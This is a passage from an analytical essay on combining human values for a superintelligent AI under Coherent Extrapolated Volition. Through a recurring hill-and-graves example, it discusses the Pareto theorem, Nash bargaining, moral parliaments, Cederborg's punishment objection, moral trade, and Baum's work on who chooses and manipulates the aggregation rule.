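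The claim that only a collective start is reversible is partly right, since changing the rules from an individual start would require everyone's consent. But a collective start can be reversed only by those who still have a say. If the 80% disenfranchised the 20%, humanity as a whole could later change its mind, but the 20% couldn't make it do so. By then, the 20% might have lost things that nobody could restore, such as their shrines or their children's faith. Yudkowsky says that the initial procedure shouldn't already have taken irreversible steps, yet he allows a majority to take one in the first round.

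Yudkowsky's modesty about writing a list of rights is reasonable, but leaving a right out can also be a mistake. If he wrote ten and got three wrong, the other seven would still be right. A provisional list that later rounds could easily amend would limit the damage from the wrong ones. The safeguard he offers instead is the Last Judge, who can stop the AI but can't change what it does. A judge who saw one minority suffering in an otherwise wonderful future would have to accept that future or give it up for everybody.

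He also tells another questioner that he would refuse to help people get some things, however coherently they wanted them, and that CEV would be right to refuse too. He doesn't explain how a procedure without built-in rights would refuse something humanity coherently wanted.

### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

Another objection to building in rights is that they can override everyone's wishes, including those of the people they protect. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2001) proved this for any principle that is given weight beyond its effect on people's utilities, such as a right to choose one's own work, a rule of fairness or a special concern for graves.

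Suppose an AI scores each state of the world by adding up people's utilities and giving one extra point for every undisturbed grave.

1. Take two plans that everyone finds equally good, one of which disturbs a forgotten grave that nobody cares about. The AI gives that plan one point less.
2. Now add a tiny amount of some good that everybody wants, such as a few pence each, to the plan that disturbs the grave. Everyone now prefers this plan.
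3. If the AI's score changes continuously with the amount of the good, a small enough addition can't make up the missing point. The AI still prefers the other plan, against everyone's wishes.

The same steps work for any score that gives different numbers to two states that everyone finds equally good. Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang questioned whether the result was fully general without assumptions such as transitivity and independence. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) replied that this was irrelevant to their main point, because their critics conceded that a conflict could arise in any society that used such a principle.

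Kaplow and Shavell object to principles of fairness because following them can make everyone worse off. The objection is powerful when preferences reflect people's own welfare, but CEV also aggregates moral convictions, and going against a unanimous conviction needn't make anyone worse off. If the AI leaves Amina to rest and Boris to work, it goes against a preference they share, but neither necessarily loses money, health or comfort.

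The objection is stronger under an ideal-advisor theory, because only the advisors' preferences could then justify the extra point. The AI would be putting its designers' opinion above everyone else's.

The theorem also matters much less for values that somebody holds sacred. If Amina puts graves before everything else, she never finds two plans equally good when one disturbs more graves, and no amount of money would make her prefer that plan. People can then never unanimously prefer to disturb a grave, so the extra point can't make the AI reject a plan that everyone prefers. The point disadvantages Boris and everyone else who wants the hospital, because it may tip a close decision against them.

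## Bargaining between moral outlooks

People who can't agree on what is right may still agree on a deal. In Tarleton's variant of CEV, the extrapolated people are supposed to do this. The deal they reach depends partly on what each would get without one, so the designer still has to decide what happens if bargaining fails.

### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a formula for the deal that reasonable bargainers would reach. A person's gain from a deal is her utility under the deal minus her utility at the disagreement point. Among the deals that leave nobody worse off than the disagreement point, Nash's solution is the one with the largest product of gains:

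(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

Here uᵢ is person i's utility under the deal and dᵢ is her utility at the disagreement point. A deal may be a lottery between several plans.

Because the formula multiplies gains instead of adding them, it needs no common scale. If all of Amina's utilities became a hundred times larger, so would every product, and the same deal would still have the largest product. A person therefore can't gain influence by becoming a utility monster in this sense. Nash proved that only this formula meets four conditions. The conditions are that no available deal would be better for everyone than the chosen one, that people in identical positions get the same, that the units and zero points of the utilities don't affect which deal is chosen, and that removing options the bargainers wouldn't have chosen doesn't affect it either, as long as the disagreement point stays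 the same.

### The hill from three starting points

Suppose that the hill becomes a rubbish tip if Amina, Boris and Chitra fail to agree. With the utilities used for adding up strengths of preference, each of them then gets 0. K gives them 1, 0.6 and 0.4, a product of 0.24, while M gives a product of 0.05 and H one of 0.04. A lottery does better than any single plan. If K has probability p and H has the rest, the product is

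(0.05 + 0.95p) × (1 − 0.4p) × (0.8 − 0.4p)

The Nash product is largest when p is about 0.7, where it reaches 0.27. Giving M any chance would lower it. The Nash solution is therefore a lottery with about a 70% chance of K and a 30% chance of H.

A tip that nobody wants is an odd baseline for measuring gains. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) consider other baselines, or disagreement points. They apply Nash's formula to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, treating the theories as the bargainers, and find no uniquely compelling disagreement point. One candidate gives each party the worst it could get from any serious option, excluding options like the tip for which there is an alternative everyone prefers. Another is a random dictator, under which each party has a chance of deciding alone.

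| If the three don't agree | Nash solution | Amina | Boris | Chitra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hill becomes a tip | 70% K, 30% H | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Each gets their own worst of K, M and H | 37% K, 63% H | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| One of them, picked at random, decides | A third each for K, M and H | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

In the last case there is no deal to make, because no lottery is better for all three people than letting chance pick the dictator. We can check this by multiplying Amina's utilities by 8, Boris's by 6 and Chitra's by 13, which makes K, M and H each total 16.8. A lottery that gave all three people more would need a total above 16.8, which no lottery has.

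The same sum shows that once the tip is ruled out, anything that helps one of the three hurts another. The starting point therefore decides the result, as the default did under the unanimity rule. A new plan could change this. If the hospital could be built on a neighbouring field, and Amina rated this at 0.85 and the other two at 0.9, the field would be the Nash solution from all three starting points.

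Without such a plan, Amina faces a 30% chance that builders will dig through the graves. If she puts the graves strictly first, the formula can't represent her preferences with a single number. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every party obeys the expected-utility axioms, and say they don't know how to adapt bargaining theory to parties that violate them. Even with this strict priority, Amina would prefer the lottery to the tip, because some chance of saving the graves is better than none. But if her duty is never to consent to desecration, she can't sign an agreement that includes a chance of it, even when her refusal makes the tip certain.

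Dara has two scales and so can't give one figure for a gain. If Dara joins the other three and the tip is the disagreement point, bargaining leads to K for certain with the graves function, but to about a 54% chance of K and a 46% chance of H with the lives function. Someone would have to choose a scale for Dara before the bargaining began.

### A parliament of delegates

In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) describes a less formal kind of bargaining, which he developed with Toby Ord. A person who is unsure which moral theory is true imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote. Someone who gave 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate some income to reducing the risk of human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates would concede every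 other issue in exchange for that.

If the delegates knew that the majority always won, a bloc with 51% of the seats would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has them believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins.

Arbital applies this model to CEV, with people in place of theories. The minority who care strongly about animals would have to use some of their limited influence to protect animals. Yudkowsky thinks this is fair, because other people might not think it fair for the programmers to build the protection in. Amina would similarly have to make concessions on other matters in exchange for the safety of the graves.

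In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) work out the voting rule and test it on a hypothetical case in which Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in a view that counts only human welfare, which favours pork pie. She has 30% credence in a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a ban on eating pork. Linguine with clams is permissible on views that together have half of her credence. Newberry and Ord still expect the parliament to choose lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it and delegates will bargain to keep worse dishes out of the lottery.

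The method works for Kira because curry is on the menu. On the hill, no two delegates could both gain by agreeing to change their votes, so each would vote for their own side's favourite plan, and K, M and H would tie. If a second person like Boris joined, H would win with two votes, while K and M would get one each. Amina's delegate would believe that K still had a one-in-four chance, although it would actually have no chance.

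The pretence also fits CEV badly. Newberry and Ord point out that the delegates in a thought experiment can be as ignorant as we like, but CEV is supposed to act on what people would want if they knew more. This version would have to hide from those people's delegates how the vote works.

Delegates might also find ways to weaken one another. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a delegate with a budget of votes could gain an advantage by creating situations so important to its rivals that they would spend their whole budgets. They did not investigate this possibility.

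### One bargain or many

Amina can trade concessions on other questions for the graves only if the parliament considers those questions together with the hill. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show how much this matters with the example of Jenny, who faces two decisions and finds two moral theories equally likely. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. The first theory slightly favours killing the one person but gives far more weight to reducing the risk of extinction. The second slightly favours helping the homeless but gives far more weight to not killing.

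If the theories bargain over each decision separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin both times. On the scale in the example, each theory's expected score is then 0. If they bargain over both decisions together, Jenny kills nobody and funds the work on extinction, and each theory scores 9 out of a possible 10.

Jenny could not work out a bargain covering every decision in her life. A superintelligence might come closer, so this problem seems less serious for CEV. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that separate votes would also bring back Condorcet's cycles.

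Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make another criticism that applies to the graves. Many people who can't decide between two charities like to split their money. Nash's formula can justify this, but it treats splitting the money as no better than tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to the winner. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split would be just as happy with the coin. Similarly, someone who would accept losing a corner of a burial ground might be appalled by a small chance of losing all of it. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to adding up the theories' scores on a suitable common scale, though they later described the question as open.

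### Cederborg's objection

The random-dictator start has a more dangerous consequence, which Thomas Cederborg pointed out. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky explains it with an example. Suppose that 1% of people would like to create Hell for everyone else, and that for its victims Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. Give the other 99% a utility of 1 for Heaven, 0 for nothing at all and −100 for Hell. If a random person becomes dictator, they can expect

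0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

For the 99%, the lottery is worse than getting nothing, so they would rather hand over every resource in the universe than let it go ahead. The 1% can therefore demand all of those resources in return for doing no harm.

An even smaller group could do the same if Hell were worse. For one person in a thousand, Hell would have to be more than 999 times as bad as Heaven is good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had found a similar pattern among moral theories: a theory with very little support can determine the outcome if failing to agree would be disastrous by its rival's standards but only slightly bad by its own.

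A rule against blackmail would not stop the people in the example, because they would create Hell even if they could not gain concessions by threatening to. Yudkowsky accepts the objection as more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He adds that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, gives a variant that is more relevant to sacred values. In it, a tiny number of believers hold that everyone else is a heretic who deserves eternal torture. They consider punishment a duty and aren't seeking resources. Cederborg assumes that each delegate represents its person perfectly and that all the delegates believe the vote is a lottery.

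1. The believers' delegates plan to vote for the worst punishment the AI could devise, because they think that even a few votes give it some chance.
2. The heretics' delegates believe this too. They would rather accept a lesser punishment almost for certain than run a small risk of the worst one.
3. The believers would also exchange a small chance of the worst punishment for a large chance of the lesser one.
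4. Nearly everyone therefore votes for the lesser punishment, and the AI carries it out.

The lesser punishment only has to be much milder than the worst thing a superintelligence could think of, so it could still be horrific. In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates a vast number of minds for each heretic to care about and tortures all of those minds. The pretence makes this worse, because the heretics could have refused the deal and easily won the real vote.

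Extrapolation might remove such beliefs where they rest on a factual mistake. But the argument requires only a few people who would still think that the wicked deserve to suffer, whatever they learned.

Telling the delegates the truth about the vote would take away the believers' power but create a different danger. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg imagines that 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly enjoy seeing the AI hurt the other 49%. If the majority is certain to win, it has no reason to hold back, however much the minority would suffer. A government that persecutes half its population faces resistance and risks civil war, but a superintelligence might not.

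Cederborg doesn't think that adding up utilities is safe either. If the AI scales everyone's utilities to the same variance, a person who sees only one option as good and all the others as equally worthless has enormous influence. With a million options, his preferred one scores about 1,000 standard deviations above the rest. If the options were all the AIs that a superintelligence could build, there would be far more of them, and he could outvote billions of people.

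### Proposed repairs

Cederborg's own remedy is to give each person a say in which preferences about them the AI counts. For example, the AI would count a preference about Steve only if the preference expressed concern for his well-being or he approved of counting it. The believers could then no longer threaten heretics with punishment, so the heretics would have no reason to accept a milder punishment.

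The rule would not stop Amina from defending the graves, since her wish doesn't concern any living person. The rule is harder to apply to her wish that Boris rest on the holy day. She may say that this wish expresses concern for his soul, and he may say that he is the best judge of his own good. A persecutor who believed that pain now would spare a heretic from Hell could make the same claim as Amina. Cederborg says any common-sense reading of the rule would exclude torture, which seems right, but in milder cases the AI would still have to decide whose idea of well-being counts.

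Another suggestion is to keep the lottery but let delegates vote only for changes that leave nobody worse off than they would be without the AI. This would rule out torture, but according to Cederborg's 2025 post it would also rule out everything else, because in a population of billions somebody will think that any given action, including doing nothing, makes things worse. A believer might rather have no AI than one that let heretics go unpunished. If other believers would tolerate such an AI in return for concessions, some changes would be possible, but the heretics would have to make those concessions to be allowed to live better.

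Arbital describes a check involving the people who contributed to building the AI. Yudkowsky designed it for a different danger, that a selfish majority would let people mistreat artificial minds.

1. The AI works out the CEV of everyone on Earth.
2. It then works out the CEV of the contributors alone, weighted by how much each contributed. This can only approve or reject the first result, and is supposed to reject it only if it is too horrible to allow.
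3. If it rejects the result, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out any part of a person's extrapolated thinking that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors' CEV votes on the new result, and if it rejects that too, the AI shuts down.

Contributors whom the believers regarded as heretics would presumably reject a future in which the AI tortured them. But the contributors' own wishes also have to be combined. If they bargained from a random-dictator baseline, a few cruel contributors could have the same power over the other contributors. The check also gives a veto to the people who happened to fund and build the AI, and to nobody else.

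Yudkowsky defends the third step as poetic justice, since people who think it acceptable to act without regard for others have little reason to complain when others exclude them. This is a good answer to someone who merely wants power, but a believer who would close every shop on the holy day without consulting anyone might reply that her authority comes from God. The step might exclude her, or it might keep her because she cares about the shopkeepers' souls.

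### Moral trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges between people with different morals that leave both sides thinking the world is a better place. For example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if he becomes a vegetarian, which he would find only slightly inconvenient. Such trades are possible even between opponents. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Since their donations would roughly cancel out, they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support.

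Trade needs a default outcome for when no deal is made, because neither side will accept a deal they consider worse than not trading. Both sides also need to be honest about what they would do without a deal. If Christopher had never intended to donate, Rebecca would have given up her campaign for nothing. An AI that could model both of them would know what each would have done without the deal.

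In the hill example, Amina's community could pay for more clinics. If K then saved 101 lives a year, Boris would prefer it to the large hospital. Because Amina gives the graves strict priority, she would give up any amount of other goods to protect them, so Boris could exploit her by demanding more and more. She would never agree to give up the graves, however many lives he offered to save in return.

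The kind of offer also matters. In the experiments on Israeli and Palestinian peace deals, offers of money made absolutists angrier, while symbolic concessions reduced their opposition. Amina might find it more acceptable to provide clinics than cash, since she could see this as a duty to the sick that she was glad to perform. She might still feel insulted if Boris asked for them in return for respecting her dead.

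### Dividing resources

Another kind of deal gives each outlook a share of the world to use as it likes. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) discuss this idea for a single person in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. In their example, Jane wants to give away her fortune but can't decide between a theory that favours deworming children abroad and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money in proportion to her confidence in each theory, and note that large philanthropists already give away billions in a similar way.

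Jane can divide her money because donating to deworming doesn't interfere with donating to soup. Division fails if under one theory she should fund fertility treatment and under the other contraception, since the two gifts would cancel each other out. In that case, Kaczmarek and colleagues would have representatives of the theories bargain, and expect them to agree on malaria nets. Division also fails when the choice is all or nothing, such as whether to push someone in front of a trolley. Substituting a smaller assault would still violate the victim's rights.

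The bargains that Moorhouse and MacAskill hope for would be easier in a very large future, because there would be more to divide. People who want uniform bliss and people who want satisfied preferences could each have their own part of the universe. Amina could give Boris's side her share of the rest of the universe in return for one hill, and Boris could save far more lives with those extra resources than by building a hospital on the hill.

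### Which duties allow a deal

Whether such deals can accommodate a sacred duty depends mostly on whose conduct it covers and whether others want the same thing.

| Duty | Exchange | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| To protect certain graves before all else | The holder will buy protection but never sell it | Works if nobody else needs the site |
| Never to break one's own oath | Anything but the oath is open to trade | Works |
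| Never to weigh a sacred thing against others | Negotiating may itself be wrong | Works if nobody has to bargain over the boundary |
| To hold a shrine that another group also claims | Perhaps in return for another sacred claim | Works only if the groups can share or take turns |
| To make everyone keep the holy day | Works if others will keep it for a price | Fails |
| To punish heretics | Works only if the holder will accept something else | Fails |

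Ord observes that a moral theory may require a person to tell the truth without giving her any duty concerning other people's lies. Two people with this duty could trade a great deal without either having to lie. Someone who refuses even to consider a trade is harder to help, because a delegate who bargained for her would be doing something she thinks is wrong. She would do better if the AI gave her community its own territory from the start and never asked what she would accept in exchange for it.

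Living apart doesn't resolve conflicts over duties that apply to everyone. A believer with a duty to punish heretics will not be satisfied if they live in another galaxy, and Boris may feel the same about sick people in a town that refuses to build hospitals. Separation also raises a problem about children, even when the adults agree to it. A child born in Amina's town has not chosen its holy day, and if Boris thinks she is entitled to leave, he can't treat the town's customs as a matter for the town alone.

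## Who chooses the aggregation rule

Adding up utilities, bargaining and requiring unanimity can give different results for the same set of values, so somebody has to choose between these methods before an AI can use one. Yudkowsky thinks programmers deserve no larger say than anyone else. But they can't avoid some extra influence, because the AI can't ask people which rule to use until it has a rule for combining their answers.

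### Decisions that come before any vote

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the designers of an AI meant to act on society's aggregate views must themselves decide whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). A society has no aggregate view until someone makes these decisions, and different decisions produce different views. Designers therefore cannot avoid taking a position on ethics by choosing CEV.

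CEV gives standing to living humans. Baum points out that this excludes animals and also future generations, who may vastly outnumber everyone alive. Farm-running robots that learned their values only from people might continue the cruelty of today's factory farms. Even among living humans, designers may disagree about whether to count violent psychopaths or children (about a quarter of the world's population is under 15).

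People who can't be consulted can take part only through a proxy who says what they would want. On the hill, Amina would gladly speak for the ancestors, and Boris for patients not yet born. Either group could easily outnumber the four living people, and the choice of proxy would largely determine what the group was taken to want.

Measurement matters because people's values look different depending on the method used. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount the future. The estimated rates range from minus 6%, at which later gains are worth more than immediate ones, to infinity, at which later gains are worth nothing. Some of the variation comes from the kinds of gain involved, but much of it seems to come from the methods. He also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that asked her how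 she ought to drive would save energy.

Extrapolation might remove contradictions like hers, but designers would still have to choose how long it runs and whether people reflect alone or together. Yudkowsky wants them to grow up together, partly because he thinks company makes people nicer. Baum replies that groups are prone to groupthink and favour their own members, and that much of the best moral philosophy came from people who worked largely alone. He also doubts that more reflection always helps. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, concluded by reasoning that having children is wrong, a view that would end humanity if everyone followed it.

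Baum needs a standard for calling Benatar's conclusion worse than common sense, and Yudkowsky would say that CEV already extrapolates that standard. People's horror at an imagined outcome comes from their own minds, so the procedure should take it into account.

Small religions have more reason to worry about measurement. Yudkowsky thinks the AI may not need much detail about individuals. He thinks it might be able to act if, for example, it were 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated people would agree on a proposal. An estimate like this can be accurate for humanity as a whole and still miss a duty that only a few thousand people hold sacred.

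Baum gives an example of two sacred values in conflict. One person thinks nobody may ever pollute heavily, and another thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive. An AI that measured the strength of these convictions might find that both are infinite. Its designers could cap the strength it assigns to anyone's conviction, but that would misrepresent both people. Using ordered lists of numbers would avoid the infinities, but the designers would still have to choose how much each conviction counts against the other.

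### A first rule that can replace itself

Baum argues that designers cannot avoid these decisions by leaving them to the AI. People can later reconsider who has a vote, he says, but the procedure's original design determines who takes part in reconsidering. In the United States and other countries, for example, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

Yudkowsky accepts that the starting point matters but thinks it only has to be satisfactory. CEV would first be used to work out what procedure humanity would want, which might be a better way of extrapolating people or something else entirely. For example, he would start with the humans alive today and let them decide whether chimpanzees should have a say in the next round. He compares this to building an AI that is just capable enough to improve its own code. Each round starts from the previous round's answer, and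 the process can stop when the answers no longer change, so it avoids an infinite regress.

The history of women's suffrage supports both sides. An electorate that wrongly excluded women eventually corrected itself, but only once enough existing voters agreed.

Even if the answers stop changing, the final answer may depend on the starting point. For example, scaling Amina's, Boris's and Chitra's utilities from 0 to 1 leads to plan K if the rubbish tip stays on the list of options, and to plan H if it is dropped. Suppose the three must now choose between these two scaling rules, and each values a rule only for the plan it leads to.

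| Scale in use | Total for the rule that leads to K | Total for the rule that leads to H | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tip | 2.00 | 1.85 | The scale with the tip |
| Without the tip | 1.20 | 1.67 | The scale without the tip |

Each rule selects itself, so an AI that started with either one would keep it however many rounds it ran. What happened to the graves would then depend on which rule the programmers wrote first. Majority voting would instead never settle on a rule if three candidates led to K, M and H, because the majority cycle over those plans would become a cycle over the rules.

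In 2000 the economist Semih Koray considered people who use a rule to choose among rules, and who rank each rule by the result it would give. He proved that a rule that treats all options alike and respects unanimity can always select itself, whatever people's preferences and whichever rules it competes against, only if it is a dictatorship. In 2004 Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson asked which voting thresholds, such as a simple majority or two-thirds, could survive a vote on their own replacement, and found that in some societies none can.

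Koray's condition is stricter than anything CEV requires. CEV's first rule is supposed to be replaceable, and it has to work only for the people who actually exist. The theorem also assumes that people judge rules only by their results, but someone might support a rule she considered fair even if she expected to lose under it. Amina could do that on most questions, but she would find it hardest on the question of the graves.

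Yudkowsky recognizes that different starting points might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. He suggests that CEV could check whether one stands out. If none did, he would accept any that gave humanity a pleasant world to live in. He notes that small things always have large effects, and that a bird chirping at the programmers' window might also change the course of history.

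This attitude makes sense if people would be content with all the end points. But a person with a sacred value may find one of them good and another unforgivable. The comparison with the bird also fails in one respect, since programmers may be able to predict where a rule leads and choose it for that reason.

### Manipulating the inputs

In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) is concerned about such programmers. Several choices of standing, measurement and aggregation are ethically defensible, so the programmers could work out which one gives the result they want, adopt it, and defend it on ethical grounds. People outside the project could also change the result by changing who is alive or what people value. Baum sorts these manipulations by the decision they affect.

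| Decision | In the design | After the design is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Group people so that one side wins, as in gerrymandering | None, because he treats any change here as a change of design |

Copying people is another way to change who counts. In a thought experiment about CEV, Dr Evil learns that his rivals' AI will soon extrapolate the volition of everyone alive and give each person equal weight. He scans his brain and makes a trillion digital copies of himself, giving each a slightly different experience in case the AI ignores exact duplicates. The other eight billion people then have less than 1% of the total weight.

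How well this works depends on the aggregation rule. In the hill example, a single copy of Boris would raise H's sum of utilities above K's. Under the unanimity rule, copying Boris would achieve nothing, because he already has a veto. But killing Amina and Dara would leave only Boris and Chitra, who agree that H is better than K.

An AI could protect itself against Dr Evil by counting very similar minds as one. But this would give less weight to a religion whose members think alike, and more to eccentrics. The AI could instead count everyone who might have existed, but it would then need a definition of a possible human mind, and whoever wrote that definition could influence the result.

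The procedure could also count only people who were alive before a certain date. Someone would then have to explain why using the population in 2000, for example, was fairer than using the one in 1900. Baum points out that the genocide of Indigenous peoples has already changed whose values an AI would find. Indigenous peoples tend to place more intrinsic value on nonhumans and future generations, and without the genocide they would make up a much larger share of humanity. A procedure that ignores this history in effect rewards the conquerors by giving their values more weight.

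Extrapolation gives some protection against copying, since it might rid Dr Evil of his ambition, but less against killing. Baum imagines one country that spends its money on AI and another that spends it on weapons. The first builds an advanced AI that will follow the values of all living humans, and the second then kills everyone in the first. He expects laws against murder to deter most people from such methods, but thinks a superintelligence might be valuable enough to tempt a state to attack, even at the risk of a nuclear winter that would harm its own people.

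Under a rule that counts only living people, there is no basis for calling this a distortion, since the dead have no standing. Baum says that condemning the killing requires an appeal to existing law or to an ethical theory that doesn't depend on aggregation. He doesn't object to every attempt to change people's values, because teaching ethics does that too. Designers therefore need a standard that separates teaching from forced assimilation. They can't find it by aggregating people's values, because those values already reflect whatever teaching and coercion took place.

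A defender of CEV could reply that the survivors, once extrapolated, would probably condemn the killing and might ask the AI to give the victims' values some weight. That is plausible if the killers were few, but in Baum's example they and their compatriots would be a much larger share of the survivors.

### Systems that combine present values

The systems researchers have built so far combine people's current values without extrapolating them. They show how designers answer Baum's questions in practice.

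Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, describe a value system with two sets of numbers. One records how strongly each value favours or opposes each action, from −1 to 1. The other records how far someone prefers one value to another, from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference. The method then looks for collective numbers that are as close as possible to everybody's. For a single comparison, where person i has the number rᵢ and the weight wᵢ, it chooses the x that minimises

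w₁|r₁ − x|ᵖ + w₂|r₂ − x|ᵖ + … + wₙ|rₙ − x|ᵖ

The designer chooses p. If p is 1, which the researchers call utilitarian, the result is a weighted median. If p is 2, it is a weighted average. As p increases, large disagreements count for more, until in the limit only the largest one counts. The researchers call this limit egalitarian. The result is then halfway between the lowest and highest numbers, whatever the weights.

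They tried the method on 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey, using two values called religiosity and permissiveness. They measured each country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness by the share of citizens who said religion was important in their lives. They took the judgements of actions from questions about divorce and same-sex couples as parents. A result above 0.5 means that religiosity comes first.

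| p | Every country counts equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| An intermediate value | 0.543 | 0.512 |
| Infinite | 0.580 | 0.580 |

Weighting countries by population puts permissiveness first when p is 1, because populous countries such as Germany, France and Britain tend to favour it. It also raises the collective judgement of adoption by same-sex couples, from the standpoint of religiosity, from −0.288 (disapproval) to 0.007 (bare acceptance). When p is infinite, Georgia at 0.94 and the Czech Republic at 0.22 alone determine the result. The other 32 countries could take any values within that range without changing it.

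In the researchers' data, 17 countries put religiosity first and 17 put permissiveness first. With equal weights and p at 1, every number between Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51 fits the data as well as 0.504 does, so the same method could have put permissiveness first with equal justification.

Lera-Leri and colleagues intend the study as an illustration of their method, not a finding about Europe. The illustration supports Baum's argument because they gave standing to countries, measured values with three survey questions, and left p and the weights to a decision-maker, whose choice determines which value comes first.

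The method handles sacred values badly. Suppose Amina's preference for the duty to the dead over the duty to the sick is 1 and Boris's is 0. Their average is 0.5, and so is the midpoint, so the AI would treat the two duties as equal, though neither Amina nor Boris does. Dara has no accurate number to give, because 0.5 would express indifference. The researchers allow people to leave comparisons out, but a blank would presumably drop out of the calculation, as if Dara had no view about the two duties.

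In *Aggregating Value Systems for Decision Support*, Lera Leri (2024) adds a second case, based on the Participatory Value Evaluation process, and again finds that the consensus depends on the ethical principle the designer chooses. In *Finding our common moral values*, Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) point out that the 2022 paper doesn't study the method's formal properties and set out what later methods should consider.

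Abia and colleagues worry that people may use the same word for different values. Two people might both put security first, although one thinks it requires widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. Security would then also come first in the collective value system, but with an averaged meaning that might match neither person's. They therefore recommend combining people's interpretations only when the differences are slight. Amina and Boris could have the same problem with "respect for human life" if only Amina thinks it covers the dead.

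They have city budgets in mind. In 2023, 137,622 people voted on Paris's participatory budget, about 6.5% of the population. A value system for the whole city could account for the views of everyone who didn't vote. They suggest choosing the collective system whose decisions would be closest to those of individuals' own systems. This would at least keep attention on the plans people have to live with. But the designers would still need a way to measure how far apart two decisions are, and Amina and Boris would disagree about how far K is from H.

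Abia and colleagues also think that calculation may be unsuitable for some tasks, such as reconciling cultural differences in public governance, and that group deliberation could replace or supplement it. In deliberation, people can explain what they mean by a value, and someone like Dara can say why she won't rank two duties. But if the group still disagrees afterward, it needs a way to decide.

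Some researchers no longer look for a single collective value system. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a society by several value systems and assigns each person to one of them. It assumes that people nearly agree on what the values mean, but the two people who disagree about guns do not. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) looks for several group agreements, because a single consensus may not represent people whose values diverge.

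This would spare Amina from being averaged with Boris, and it suits decisions that each group can make for itself. But the hill can have only one plan, so the groups would still need a rule for settling their dispute. Someone must also decide how to form the groups. Baum compares this with drawing electoral districts, where the boundaries can determine who wins.

These models also restrict what a person's values can look like. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) gives each person a complete ranking and represents it by giving the values positive weights that add up to one. This format can't represent Dara's gaps or a strict lexical priority.

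### Choosing principles instead

Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's views can't replace moral reasoning because it moves the moral choices somewhere else, often where nobody can see them. Their example is a system that must decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", a famous photograph that shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. Removing the post protects children. Leaving it up preserves a historical record and keeps a public-domain image available, but raises concerns about the dignity of the woman in the picture, who is still alive.

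If the system counts the considerations in favour of each option, leaving the picture up wins two to one. If it compares only the strongest consideration for each option, the two may tie. If any unfavourable consideration can veto an option, the system may permit neither. Polling the public wouldn't avoid the problem, because each respondent would have to weigh the same considerations and the designers would have to combine the answers.

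Baum and Slavkovik mention lexical ordering as one way to handle values that may be incommensurable. Their model of collective choice also accepts rankings with gaps and may return several options. It could therefore take Dara's ranking as it stands, but if it returned both K and H, something else would have to choose between them.

Designers could also stop aggregating and give the AI an ethical view of their own choosing. Baum suggests a hybrid, in which the AI mainly maximises total experienced well-being and follows society's wishes wherever this barely reduces that total. Such an AI would have a reason to resist a majority that wanted to torment a minority, and killing opponents would not change its main goal. It would also settle the dispute over the hill in Boris's favour. Saving forty more people a year would almost certainly outweigh any distress about the graves, so Amina would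 have a say only on details that barely affected anyone's well-being. Baum accepts that a view chosen in advance needs its own justification.

The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling take a less partisan approach. As Baum and Slavkovik describe it, an AI would follow principles reached through a fair process of deliberation. Gabriel starts from John Rawls's idea that people hold many reasonable but conflicting moral beliefs. A principle for living with such disagreement doesn't have to state what anyone would want after ideal reflection. For example, Amina and Boris might agree that a council with members from both sides should decide disputes over burial grounds, although neither would change their mind about this one.

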